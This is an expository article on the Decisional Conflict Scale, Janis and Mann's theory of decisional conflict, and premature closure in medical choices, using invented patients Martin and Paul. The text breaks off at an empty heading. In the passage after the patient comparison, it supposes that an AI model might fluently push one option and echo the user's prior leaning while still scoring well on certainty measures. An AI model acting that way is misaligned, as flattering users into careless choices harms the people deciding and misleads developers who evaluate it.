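# Decisional conflict and certainty scales, and the risk of premature closure

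## What is decisional conflict, and why might less of it be a bad sign?

Decisional conflict is uncertainty about which course of action to take. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann developed the idea while studying how people behave under the strain of hard choices, and nurses later adopted it as a formal diagnosis. Health researchers measure it most often with the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), a 16-item questionnaire scored from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). If patients report less conflict after using a leaflet or a video about their treatment options, researchers usually take that as a sign that the tool helped, and some have begun to judge AI assistants the same way. But less conflict is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can become sure of a choice by giving up thinking about it as well as by thinking it through.

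According to O'Connor's *User Manual* for the scale (1993), decisional conflict is more likely when outcomes are risky or uncertain, the stakes are high, the choice means trading one valued thing for another, or the person might regret giving up what the rejected option offered. People in conflict say they are unsure, talk about what could go wrong, go back and forth, and put the decision off. Some become tense or distressed, or start to question their own values. Some of this comes with the choice itself, and help can't remove it. But people are also more uncertain when they feel uninformed, unclear about what matters to them, unsupported or under pressure, and O'Connor thinks good support can change those feelings.

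### Choices without a right answer

Most research on decisional conflict concerns preference-sensitive decisions, in which the best option depends on the person's values as well as the facts. Early breast cancer calls for such a decision, whereas a broken hip does not, because there is no serious alternative to surgical repair. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* explains that clinical trials found about the same survival after mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, as after lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor. But a woman who has a mastectomy loses the breast and may want reconstructive surgery, while a woman who has a lumpectomy may need radiation or chemotherapy and lives with the risk that the cancer will return in the same place. The better choice for her depends on which of these consequences she minds more.

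Even so, surgeons' opinions have often settled the matter. The Dartmouth researchers, who map how medical care varies across the United States, found that 48% of older women with early breast cancer around Elyria, Ohio, had a lumpectomy in 1992–93, compared with 23% in Cleveland, less than 12% in Columbus, and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Women's wishes are unlikely to differ that much from town to town. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that the surgeon doing nearly all the breast cancer operations there strongly advocated mastectomy and did not offer lumpectomy. The figures don't measure how sure those patients felt, but a patient who has heard of only one option has little reason to feel torn.

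Patient decision aids are meant to correct this. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) write in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* that an aid should at least make the decision explicit, give evidence about the options and their benefits and harms, and help people work out which features matter most to them. Their review covers 209 trials and 71 decisions. Most aids are pamphlets, videos or web pages, and Cochrane's plain-language summary of the review, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, describes them as a supplement to talking with a clinician, not a replacement. Aids can change what people choose. When two American group practices introduced one for men with enlarged prostates in the early 1990s, the rate of prostate surgery fell by 40%, according to the Dartmouth Atlas Project, while the rate at a comparison site did not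 change.

A good decision aid can also appropriately leave someone undecided, because two or more options may be about equally good for that person. Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie (2018) call this decisional equipoise in *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality*, and distinguish it from clinical equipoise, in which the medical evidence favors neither treatment. A woman who dreads losing her breast is not in decisional equipoise about mastectomy, even if her chances of survival are the same without it. Conversely, when the evidence favors one treatment on survival, a patient who cares about its side effects may still find the choice very close. Kaltoft and colleagues point out that learning more can move a person toward equipoise, so that they report feeling both better informed and less certain. Researchers disagree about whether a decision aid should be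 rated lower when that happens.

### Settling too early

Premature closure means settling on an option before considering the alternatives and the relevant information. The term is most familiar from clinical diagnosis. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) analyzed 100 cases of diagnostic error, 90 of which involved injury, including 33 deaths. The most common cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stopped considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis.

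An experiment published in April 2026 comes close to observing premature closure directly. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases to diagnose. Some versions of each case included a striking but misleading detail, such as an old prostate cancer in a man who actually had cirrhosis of the liver. On a scale where 1 means every diagnosis was fully correct, students averaged 0.27 without such a detail. When the detail came at the start, they averaged 0.11 and read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. When it came at the end, they averaged 0.17, but their reading time did not reliably change. It looks as though students who saw the misleading detail early made up their minds and skimmed the rest.

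Al Essa and colleagues attribute premature closure to doctors' confidence in an early hypothesis. This is plausible, but they did not measure confidence. They also told the students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which may have increased the effect. They acknowledge that some students may have read on only to confirm what they already believed, which is slightly different from premature closure.

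In diagnosis, a later test can expose the mistake of settling too early. A patient who settles too early on a preference-sensitive choice may never find out, because no test will show that the option was wrong for that person. Skipping a proper search is a fault even if the search would have led to the same option. A person who has closed early has also stopped feeling torn and will say so on a questionnaire, so low conflict can be a bad sign. Some conflict may even be useful. Shepherd's (2022) *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research*, a paper on people who decide for relatives who cannot, reports the view that conflict encourages proper deliberation and is a normal response to a hard choice.

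### Being sure, feeling informed, knowing, and choosing by one's values

Someone who says "I know what I want" may mean several things. Certainty is the feeling that an option is the right one. Feeling informed is a person's own report of knowing the options, benefits and risks. Measured knowledge is the person's score on a test of facts about those options. Values congruence is agreement between the option chosen and the values the person has stated. It is missing, for example, when a man says he cares most about avoiding an operation and then signs up for one.

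Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, distinguish the decision-making process, which includes feeling informed and feeling clear about one's goals, from decision quality, which includes knowledge and values congruence. They do not count patients' impressions of how much they know as evidence of knowledge, so researchers have to ask factual questions. To establish values congruence, researchers usually have to find out the patient's goals, record which option the patient chose, and calculate how well the two match.

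How informed patients feel can be unrelated to how informed they are. *An interactive, online decision aid assessing patient goals and preferences* (2024), a small pilot study of a decision aid for people with a narrowed heart valve, found no correlation at the outset between how much patients thought they knew and how much they actually knew (−0.02). After they had used the aid and seen a clinician, the correlation was 0.51. These numbers are rough because the study had so few patients, but they suggest that people judge their own knowledge of a subject poorly until someone has taught them about it.

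### Why researchers ask people how they feel

Feelings are an uncertain guide, but researchers cannot check whether patients chose correctly, because a preference-sensitive decision has no external standard for the right choice. Witt (2022), in *An Objective Measure of Decisional Clarity to Assess Decision Aid Effectiveness*, observes that this makes it hard to tell whether a decision aid has helped.

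Sepucha and colleagues give several reasons not to judge patients' decisions by their later health. The outcomes are uncertain, so the fair way to judge a decision is by the odds when it was made. A patient may choose surgery for good reasons and then suffer a severe complication that nobody foresaw. That is a reason to improve the operation, but it does not make the decision a bad one. Psychologists call judging decisions by their results "outcome bias". Such luck would average out over a large enough trial, but disagreement about what counts as a good result would not. Some patients will give up a chance of longer survival to avoid the side effects of chemotherapy and others will not, so scoring everyone on survival would penalize some patients who got what they wanted.

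The remaining option was to ask the patients. In *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), O'Connor explained that she had developed the DCS because researchers lacked instruments for evaluating decision aids. The DCS is also practical because the same questions serve for almost any decision. A knowledge test needs new questions for every disease, and researchers have never agreed on how to calculate values congruence. Accordingly, of the 86 trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined, 47 used the DCS and 13 measured values congruence. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman and colleagues, 2021) found that only 12 of 49 newer trials measured values congruence. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 earlier reviews and found that there was still no consensus on how to define or score an informed choice.

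A proxy measure is something easy to measure that stands in for what we care about. For example, *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* (2025) treats regret as a proxy for the quality of the decision-making process. A DCS score becomes a proxy measure when researchers take it as evidence that patients deliberated well. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's official description, *Decisional Conflict Scale*, refers only to "personal perceptions". The scale could measure those perceptions perfectly and still mislead as a proxy if something changed how people felt about a decision without changing how they made it.

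### Two patients with the same score

Martin and Paul are two invented patients. Both are 60, both have early prostate cancer that has not spread, and both can choose between surgery and active monitoring, in which doctors test regularly and treat the cancer if it advances. The medical evidence does not settle the choice. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy and followed them for a median of 15 years. Few men in any group died of prostate cancer. Among those under 65, the figure was 1.5% with monitoring and 1.7% with surgery, according to CancerNetwork's *long term mortality low regardless of treatment in local prostate cancer*. Surgery removes the cancer but carries a substantial risk of incontinence and impotence.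 A man who chooses monitoring avoids the operation but lives with a cancer that might progress.

Martin takes a week to decide. He reads a decision aid, asks his doctor about the side effects, and tries to imagine waiting for test results every few months, and then wearing pads instead. He talks to his wife. He concludes that he could put up with the waiting, and chooses monitoring.

A confident adviser tells Paul that the sensible thing to do with cancer is to get it out, and that any man his age would do the same. Paul is relieved. Five minutes later he has chosen surgery, and neither of them has mentioned the risk of impotence.

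A researcher now asks both men how far they agree with the statement "I feel sure about what to choose." Both agree strongly, so they get the same score on a certainty scale. They may also give the same answers when asked whether they feel informed, since Paul does not know what he was not told. He may even say that nobody pressured him, because the advice felt like help.

A short test of facts would distinguish Paul from Martin, but a check on values congruence might not. If Paul happens to care most about being rid of the cancer, surgery suits him even though he chose it without examining the choice. Their later health could wrongly make Paul's decision look better than Martin's, since Paul may recover without side effects while Martin turns out to be one of the few whose cancer spreads.

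If Martin had still felt torn after the same careful week because the two options seemed so close, he would have scored worse than Paul.

When a decision aid lowers the average score in a trial, the patients may have done what Martin did or what Paul did, and the score alone does not show which. The same question arises for an AI assistant, except that a single assistant can play both roles. In one conversation it can act like Martin's decision aid, setting out the options and asking what matters to the user. In the next it can act like Paul's adviser, fluently recommending one option and agreeing with whatever the user was already inclined to do. Developers who judged it only by how sure people felt afterward would count both conversations as successes.

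## What did Janis and Mann say conflict does to a decision?

In *Decision Making* (1977), Irving Janis and Leon Mann argued that conflict can make people decide more or less carefully, depending on how severe it is and whether they expect to resolve it. People who feel no conflict have little reason to look for alternatives, while those in severe conflict may search in a panic or avoid thinking about the choice at all. People are most likely to search carefully between these extremes, when they are worried but still expect to find a good answer.

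The theory grew out of research on how people react to warnings of floods, air raids, severe illness and other dangers. Tait (1986) reviewed and tested it in a master's thesis, *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, and wrote that Janis and Mann meant it to cover any decision that makes people somewhat anxious about missing their goals or giving up too much. They expected a decision to be more stressful when it seemed likely to leave more goals unmet and when those goals mattered more. When a new threat or opportunity appears, stress also depends on how committed the person is to the present course.

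### Four questions and five ways of coping

Janis and Mann thought that people in this position ask themselves up to four questions, and that the answers determine how they cope. Suppose Martin, the invented patient who chose monitoring for his early prostate cancer, gets a worrying test result a year later.

He first asks whether he runs a serious risk if he does not change course. If he thinks he doesn't, he carries on with monitoring and looks no further. Janis and Mann called this unconflicted adherence.

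If he does see a risk, he asks whether changing course would also be seriously risky. If surgery seems safe enough, he books the operation without looking into it or asking about radiotherapy. In this pattern, called unconflicted change, people take whichever new option is most obvious or most strongly recommended, according to Filipe, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) in *Validation and invariance across age and gender for the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire*. Paul fits that description because he chose surgery in five minutes on the word of a confident adviser.

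If both courses look dangerous, Martin is in conflict, and he asks whether he can realistically hope for a better solution. If he has lost hope, he is likely to fall into defensive avoidance and keep away from anything that reminds him of the danger. He may procrastinate, shift responsibility, perhaps by telling his surgeon to decide, or bolster the least objectionable option by exaggerating its advantages and playing down its drawbacks.

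If he still hopes to find a better option, he asks whether there is enough time to search. A man who believes he must decide tonight may become hypervigilant, scanning the obvious options in near panic and seizing the first one that seems to offer relief. If he thinks he has time, he is likely to be vigilant, which means he searches thoroughly, weighs the options without bias and then chooses. Janis and Mann regarded the other four patterns, including hypervigilance, as defective.

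### What vigilance requires

Janis and Mann gave seven criteria for vigilant decision making, which Tait quotes in full. As far as their abilities allow, vigilant people:

1. consider a wide range of options;
2. take stock of all the goals and values that the choice affects;
3. weigh what they know about the costs, risks and benefits of each option;
4. search hard for new information that would help them judge the options;
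5. take in new information and expert advice correctly, even when it counts against the option they first preferred;
6. go back over the good and bad consequences of every known option, including those they had ruled out, before choosing;
7. plan in detail how to carry out the choice, and what to do if the known risks materialize.

Janis and Mann suggested imagining a scale from zero to ten for how fully each criterion is met. None of the criteria concerns how sure the person feels at the end.

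Janis and Mann expected vigilant people to be more satisfied with their decisions and more likely to stick to them. But people can be satisfied with a careless decision, so satisfaction is not good evidence of vigilance. This matters for the Decisional Conflict Scale because it includes statements about being satisfied with the decision and expecting to stick with it.

### The balance sheet

Janis and Mann recommended a decisional balance sheet to help people search more thoroughly. For each option, the person writes down the expected gains and losses under four headings: practical effects on oneself, practical effects on other people who matter, how those people will regard the choice, and how one will regard oneself. Martin would list incontinence as a possible practical loss from surgery. He might also admit that he dreads his brother thinking him reckless for leaving a cancer in place,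 a fear he could easily omit from an ordinary list of pros and cons.

It is less clear that filling in such a sheet improves decisions. *The influence of decision aids on high school students' satisfaction* (Kmett, 1999) compared students who made their actual college choice using a list of pros and cons, a computer program, or no aid. Among students who recalled the basis for their choice less accurately, those who had used either aid were more satisfied after one term. This is somewhat reassuring, because earlier research by the psychologist Timothy Wilson had suggested that examining their reasons can make people less satisfied with the outcome. But satisfaction is also a feeling, and students can be happy at a college they chose badly.

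*Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes* describes an invitation with a balance sheet, on which people wrote down the good and bad consequences of attending before deciding whether to go, stay away or think about it more. The researchers used a better outcome, counting a choice as informed if the person knew enough and acted in line with their own values. In a randomized study of volunteers, 49.6% of those who received the new invitation made an informed choice, compared with 7.2% of those who received the standard one. Two weeks later the figures were 42.9% and 11.2%. The gain came from better knowledge of the benefits and drawbacks of screening, while attitudes and intentions did not change. The balance sheet was meant to help people act on their values, so the study gives little evidence that the sheet itself helped.

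A balance sheet may also leave people more torn. In a 2015 paper on counseling people who want to change a habit, Miller and Rose concluded that weighing pros and cons can strengthen the commitment of someone who has already decided to change, but may weaken it in someone who is still ambivalent.

### The Melbourne questionnaire

Twenty years after the book, Mann, Burnett, Radford and Ford (1997) published the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which measures how people usually cope with decisions. It replaced an earlier questionnaire named after Flinders University. Filipe and colleagues explain that Mann's team compared three ways of grouping the answers and found that treating each strategy separately fitted best. The simplest grouping separated vigilance from everything else, and the other put all the forms of avoidance together.

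The final version has 22 items on four scales: vigilance, hypervigilance, procrastination and buck-passing. People mark each item as not true for them (0), sometimes true (1) or true (2). *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire*, a summary from the University of British Columbia's Sauder business school, gives the example items "I like to consider all of the alternatives" for vigilance and "I prefer to leave decisions to others" for buck-passing. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a scale go together and normally has a maximum of 1, ranged from .74 to .87.

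Filipe and colleagues found the same four scales in a sample of 523 Portuguese adults. People who scored high on vigilance tended to be more satisfied with their lives and more confident as decision makers, while those who scored high on the other scales tended to be less satisfied and less confident. But these are all self-reports, so people who think well of themselves may give flattering answers throughout, and someone who says they like to consider all the alternatives may not do it. Vigilance scores on the Flinders version did modestly predict first-year students' academic results a year later.

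The Melbourne questionnaire also has no scale for either of the unconflicted patterns. Mann and his colleagues had thought procrastination and buck-passing could serve as proxies for unconflicted adherence, and rationalization for unconflicted change, but the final version has no rationalization scale. In their conclusion, which Psychology Roots reprints, they said they had validated vigilance, hypervigilance and defensive avoidance. So even a questionnaire built on the theory could easily miss people who decide badly because nothing worries them.

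### Does the theory hold up?

Janis and Mann never tested their main prediction directly. As Tait points out, they relied heavily on reinterpreting past decisions, such as Admiral Kimmel's failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, and on experiments that compared their theory with rival ones. They acknowledged that none of these studies was decisive.

Tait tried to test the theory with questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies, most of which had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. If the theory was right, executives under moderate stress should have decided most carefully. They did consider the most alternative sites, but the effect fell short of the usual .05 significance level (p < .08). Estimating risks and reexamining rejected sites became more common as stress rose, instead of peaking at moderate stress. The number of factors that executives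 researched was unrelated to stress, and moderate stress did not go with better decisions. Tait also concluded that vigilance is not one thing, because the different kinds of care did not rise and fall together.

This is poor support for the theory, but it does little to refute it. Some executives were recalling decisions up to five years old, and Tait measured each kind of care with a single question. She also suspected that none of the executives had been under extreme stress, in which case her data could not show the harm it does. In a 1980 review of the book, Aldag had already objected that most of its evidence came from situations far more stressful than ordinary business. That objection has less force for patients with cancer, because severe illness was one of the dangers Janis and Mann started from.

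More fundamentally, the theory may be untestable. Tait found the four defective patterns very hard to tell apart by Janis and Mann's own criteria. Researchers can't ethically put people under extreme stress, and people who are deceiving themselves will not report it accurately. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because having too many options to examine can itself be stressful. Putting off a decision is also not always a mistake. *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* found that less confident people were more likely to defer, as Janis and Mann would expect, but its discussion notes that waiting can make people more certain and so more likely to act.

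The idea that worry can improve a decision has better support. In five experiments, people prompted to think about regret took longer to decide, and in three of the five they also gathered more information.

### What low conflict can mean

Even if Janis and Mann were wrong about how much stress is best, their theory gives several reasons why a person might report little conflict. The person may have searched carefully and found a clear winner, never noticed a risk, or bolstered one option until the others no longer appealed. A University of Calgary handout on choosing an occupation describes defensive avoidance as a state of low stress and anxiety, even though in the theory it begins with severe conflict. A researcher who meets such a person after the bolstering would see the low stress but not the conflict that came before it.

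Some evidence suggests that bolstering makes choices feel easier. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* examined "coherence shifting", in which people change their views of the options before choosing, so that one option looks better all round. Among about 60 participants, those who shifted more rated the decision as less difficult afterward (r = −.34) and described themselves as less hypervigilant on the Melbourne scale (r = −.31). These correlations are moderate and don't prove that the shifting made the decision feel easier. If it did, the people who had distorted the options most would score best on a questionnaire about how easy the decision felt.

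The theory also implies that good support will sometimes raise conflict. If a nurse told Paul about the risk of impotence, he might see for the first time that surgery could take away something he cares about. He would then be in conflict, and if he had some hope and enough time, he might start to search.

### How conflict became a need

The DCS draws on Janis and Mann through the nursing diagnosis of decisional conflict, which O'Connor credits to the North American Nursing Diagnosis Association. Nurses use a diagnosis to identify a problem they can act on, so the emphasis moved from how people cope with conflict to what keeps them uncertain and how to help. Nurses look for signs that a patient is visibly struggling, and a complacent patient shows none of these.

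The Ottawa Decision Support Framework, the basis for many patient decision aids, goes further. *Conceptual Framework Underlying Ottawa Patient Decision Aids*, a training chapter from the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, lists decisional conflict among the "unresolved decisional needs" that can make decisions worse. Clinicians are supposed to reduce it by dealing with its causes. If a patient's values are unclear, for example, the clinician describes what the outcomes are like. The chapter links unresolved needs to delay, regret, dissatisfaction and blaming the practitioner.

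This makes sense for a patient who is torn because nobody has explained the options, but it leaves out Janis and Mann's idea that conflict can prompt people to search. Shepherd describes decisional conflict theory as treating conflict as undesirable, which is accurate about how health researchers came to use the construct but less accurate about Janis and Mann's own view.

The framework can still account for a patient like Paul, because OHRI also counts unrealistic expectations and a "polarized leaning toward an option" as needs. Paul is leaning hard toward surgery and may well expect too much of it, so a clinician who worked through the whole list would have reason to slow him down, even if he reported no conflict.

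## How is the Decisional Conflict Scale built, and how well has it been validated?

O'Connor built the DCS around the needs listed in the Ottawa framework. Three of its 16 statements concern uncertainty itself, nine concern feelings that good support might change, and four concern how good the decision seems to the person who made it. The person first says which option they prefer, or that they are unsure, but this answer does not count toward the score. They then rate each statement with the preferred option in mind, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". This table gives the statements from O'Connor's manual in shortened form.

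| Subscale | Statements |
|---|---|
| Informed | I know the options; I know their benefits; I know their risks and side effects |
| Values clarity | I am clear which benefits matter most; which risks and side effects matter most; whether benefits or risks matter more |
| Support | I have enough support from others; nobody is pressuring me; I have enough advice |
| Uncertainty | I am clear about the best choice; I feel sure; the decision is easy |
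| Effective decision | My choice is informed; it reflects what matters to me; I expect to stick with it; I am satisfied with it |

Every item is a self-report, so Paul can say he knows the risks of surgery without having heard about impotence. By contrast, in the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, which Sprosen and colleagues describe in their review, people in cancer trials answer factual questions about what they agreed to, then separately rate how well they think they understood it.

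The effective decision subscale has an especially misleading label. O'Connor calls a score of 0 a "good decision" and a score of 100 a "bad decision". But the four items only measure whether the person is pleased with the choice and thinks it was informed, so Paul could strongly agree with all of them.

### Turning answers into a score

"Strongly agree" counts as 0, "agree" as 1, "neither" as 2, "disagree" as 3 and "strongly disagree" as 4. The total is then:

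DCS score = (sum of the 16 items ÷ 16) × 25

The total score is the average of the 16 answers, numbered from 0 to 4, multiplied by 25 to give a scale from 0 to 100. Each subscale score is calculated the same way from its own items. Some researchers number the answers from 1 to 5 and report the average, so readers have to subtract 1 and multiply by 25 to compare results. For example, an average of 2.2 on that scale is a DCS score of 30.

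Someone who answers "agree" throughout gets 16 points, which makes a score of exactly 25.

Suppose that Martin, after his careful week, still feels torn. He disagrees with the three uncertainty items and strongly agrees with all the others. His items add up to 9, so his total score is 9 ÷ 16 × 25, or about 14, which looks like very little conflict. But his score on the uncertainty subscale is 9 ÷ 3 × 25, or 75. Another patient could get the same total by disagreeing with the three statements about being informed and strongly agreeing with the rest, including those about being sure of his choice. The total score therefore can't distinguish a patient who knows the options but can't decide from one who has decided without knowing them.

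The total hides uncertainty because only three of the 16 items measure it. Even if Martin strongly disagreed with all three, they would add only 18.75 points. The effect is smaller in real patients. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, the average score was 27 overall but 37 on the uncertainty subscale. A reader who saw only the total would have thought these patients noticeably surer than they were, though fewer than 50 completed the scale and their answers varied widely.

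### Where 25 and 37.5 come from

According to O'Connor's manual, people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about going ahead. The manual cites no study for these thresholds. Pozzar, Berry and Hong (2019), in *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, attribute them to a 1998 randomized trial of a decision aid for postmenopausal women considering long-term hormone therapy. That is a narrow basis for thresholds that researchers now apply to decisions as different as taking antibiotics and refusing resuscitation.

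Researchers also disagree about which threshold to use. Thompson-Leduc, Turcotte and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of clinically significant decisional conflict*, counted a score of 25 or more as clinically significant. Between 10.3% and 31.1% of patients met this threshold in five Canadian primary care studies with 1,338 patients in total. *Validating care and treatment scenarios for measuring decisional conflict* requires a score above 25, and the study of advanced cancer patients uses a threshold of 37.5. A patient who agrees with every statement on the questionnaire therefore has clinically significant conflict under the first threshold but not the other two. A patient could reach 37.5 by agreeing with half the statements and neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the rest.

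Thompson-Leduc and colleagues defend the lower threshold on the grounds that conflict at that level is associated with delay, regret, nervousness and a greater intention to sue the doctor. But if these problems gradually become more common as scores rise, there may be no particular score at which conflict becomes harmful. The thresholds also concern whether people act on their decisions, not whether they thought about them. Paul would score far below 25 and would probably go through with the surgery.

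### Simpler versions

Some people find it hard to respond to statements, so O'Connor also offers the scale as questions. This 16-item version covers the same topics, and the possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "unsure", "probably no" and "no". When she updated the manual in 2010, she did not yet have reliability results for the question version.

The 10-item version is for people with limited reading skills. It leaves out the effective decision subscale, the item on whether benefits or risks matter more, and the item on whether the decision is easy. The only answers are "yes" (0), "unsure" (2) and "no" (4), so the score moves in larger steps, and a single "no" adds 10 points. Someone who answers "no" to both remaining uncertainty questions and "yes" to everything else scores 20, which is below both thresholds. A fourth version, the SURE test, has four questions and is meant for clinics.

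### The first validation

In *Validation of a decisional conflict scale*, O'Connor tested the scale on 909 people who were deciding about influenza immunization or breast cancer screening. Some of them answered again two weeks later, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81, so their relative scores were fairly stable. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.78 to 0.92.

She then checked whether the scale could distinguish groups that ought to differ. People who firmly intended to accept or decline the vaccine or the screening had lower conflict scores than people who were uncertain. This is reassuring, but it was an easy test, because a questionnaire that includes a statement about feeling sure should pick out people who say they are unsure. The second comparison was more informative because it involved behavior. People who had accepted or rejected immunization scored lower than those who had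 put off deciding. The manual gives the difference between people who make decisions and those who delay them as 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, which is moderate to large.

The correlation with knowledge was much weaker (r = −0.16). People who did better on a test of facts reported slightly less conflict, but knowledge accounted for less than 3% of the variation in conflict scores. The manual lists this correlation as evidence for the scale's validity without mentioning how small it was.

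O'Connor herself called for testing the scale on harder decisions and checking whether scores respond to change. A flu shot involves few of the trade-offs that make choosing a prostate cancer treatment so difficult.

The questionnaire has also changed since then. EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, lists the 1995 items. Agreeing with five of them, such as that the decision was hard or that the person felt pressure from others, raised the score. In the current version, from 2005, agreeing with any item lowers it. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. The older wording partly offset this tendency by raising their scores on some items, but in the current version they appear to have little conflict. Even so, Thompson-Leduc and colleagues and Sprosen and colleagues both still give the 1995 reliability figures for the scale.

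### "59 times more likely"

According to the manual, for every "unit increase" in the DCS (the unit is not defined), people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay, 5 times more likely to regret the decision and 3 times more likely to fail a knowledge test.

The figures come from a master's thesis, Sun's *Predicting downstream effects of high decisional conflict* (2005), which pooled data on individual patients from 10 clinical trials. Sun found that the odds of regret were 5.52 times higher per unit of decisional conflict, but her abstract doesn't define the unit either. It can hardly be one point on the 100-point scale, because the odds would then rise almost two billionfold between a score of 25 and a score of 37.5. The unit may be one step on the 1-to-5 answer scale, which equals 25 points. A 10-point difference would then roughly double the odds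 of regret, which is believable. This is a guess, but it would be misleading to quote the manual's figures as if they applied to single points.

The figures are also odds ratios, which the manual misreports as "times more likely". Sun's odds ratio for delay was 23.81. If 10% of people with low scores delayed, that ratio would mean about 73% of people scoring one unit higher did. The higher-scoring group would be about seven times as likely to delay, not 23 times.

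| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the status quo | 59.37 | 4.09 to 861.05 |
| Delay | 23.81 | 4.66 to 121.51 |
| Regret | 5.52 | 3.35 to 9.12 |
| Change from active treatment | 3.39 | 1.42 to 8.00 |
| Knowledge deficit (uninformed subscale only) | 3.10 | 1.58 to 6.05 |

The well-known figure of 59 applies only to people who had chosen the status quo, and its confidence interval is so wide that the true figure could be 4 or 800. For people who had chosen an active treatment, the figure was 3.39. The knowledge result is for one subscale, not the total score.

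Still, these results show that people who report more conflict are more likely to delay, change course and feel regret. In a later study, *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, clinically significant conflict was strongly associated with regret even after the researchers adjusted for other factors, although most patients regretted little. The manual also cites a study in which men imagined scenarios about prostate cancer screening. They were 19% more likely to blame their doctor for a bad outcome with each additional unit of conflict, but imagined scenarios are weak evidence of how real patients react when something goes wrong.

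Predicting these outcomes is useful, but none of them is the same as deciding badly. A patient may change course because he has learned something, or stick with his choice only because he hasn't. Sun was careful about this distinction for knowledge, concluding that low scores on the uninformed subscale "do not guarantee the patient is well informed" and advising clinicians to check with follow-up questions.

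### Five subscales, or three, or one?

If the five subscales measure five different things, answers to items within a subscale should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to items in other subscales. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items by how people answer them. They have often not found the five groups.

In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of Decisional Conflict Scale*, Zhai, Ning and Wang (2022) gave the question version to 107 young women in Hong Kong who were deciding about HPV vaccination. The five-subscale structure fitted their answers poorly. The items seemed to form three groups instead: feeling informed merged with values clarity, uncertainty merged with effective decision, and support stood alone. An earlier study of Hong Kong women choosing breast cancer surgery had found the same three groups.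 But Zhai and colleagues' own three-group version also fitted poorly when they tested it. The 10-item version with four subscales fitted well, and they recommended using its total score instead of its subscores.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that feeling informed and values clarity merged because both sets of items depend on knowing the options. If so, a patient who says she is clear about which risks matter most may mean only that she knows what the risks are.

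The women also answered five true-or-false questions about HPV. Those who knew more had somewhat lower total scores (correlations between −0.24 and −0.30), but scores on the informed subscale were unrelated to knowledge. The test was short and most women did well on it, which would make any relationship harder to detect. It is still a concern that the subscale about knowledge was less closely related to test results than the total score was.

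In *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric assessment of the statement format Decisional Conflict Scale*, Lu, Mu and colleagues (2019) translated the statements into Mandarin and put them online, where 437 people answered about flu immunization and 238 about breast cancer screening. They recovered five groups of items only after removing three items. When 30 students took the scale twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.53, well below O'Connor's 0.81, although the figure is imprecise with so few students.

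Translation can also change what an item means. Lu and colleagues tried their draft on two ten-year-old girls to make sure the language was simple. The girls didn't understand "informed choice", so the researchers added that it means "you fully understand". They also changed the statement about feeling sure what to choose to one about knowing what one wants to choose, as the girls suggested. Both changes made the questionnaire easier to read, but the second also changed the item's meaning, because a person can know what she wants without feeling sure that it is right.

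People in this study who had just said they were unsure scored surprisingly low, averaging 33.7 for flu immunization and 32.1 for breast screening, compared with 24.3 and 25.1 for people who were sure. Both of the unsure group's averages are below the 37.5 threshold. Even on the uncertainty subscale, the unsure group averaged about 35, which is closer to "agree" than to "neither". A tendency to agree with statements would explain this, but the decisions were also hypothetical, and respondents may not have felt much conflict about them.

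Results for other Chinese versions are mixed. *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* uses a version with three subscales, but this one combines support with effective decision and keeps uncertainty separate. In *Associations between fear of medical imaging radiation, risk perception*, Lu's translation with all 16 items and five subscales fitted the data well. However, that study describes "strongly agree" as the highest-scoring answer and high scores as more conflict, which would be backwards for these items unless the researchers reversed the answers first.

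The scale's total score is more reliable than its subscale scores. *The influence of spirituality on decision-making in palliative care outpatients* reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 for the whole scale among 95 patients, but 0.51 for the uncertainty subscale and 0.42 for the support subscale. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The total score can mask uncertainty, and the uncertainty subscale is not always reliable enough to detect it.

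The subscales also respond differently to decision support. O'Connor reports that when researchers compare ways of supporting decisions, scores on the informed subscale consistently differ by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while scores on the uncertainty subscale differ by 0.06 to 0.3. A Society for Medical Decision Making conference abstract describes a similar result for end-of-life decisions, where the uncertainty subscale did not distinguish patients who had a 30- to 45-minute interview with a trained nurse from the control group. So when a decision aid lowers the total score, patients may feel better informed without feeling much surer.

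### What each item contributes

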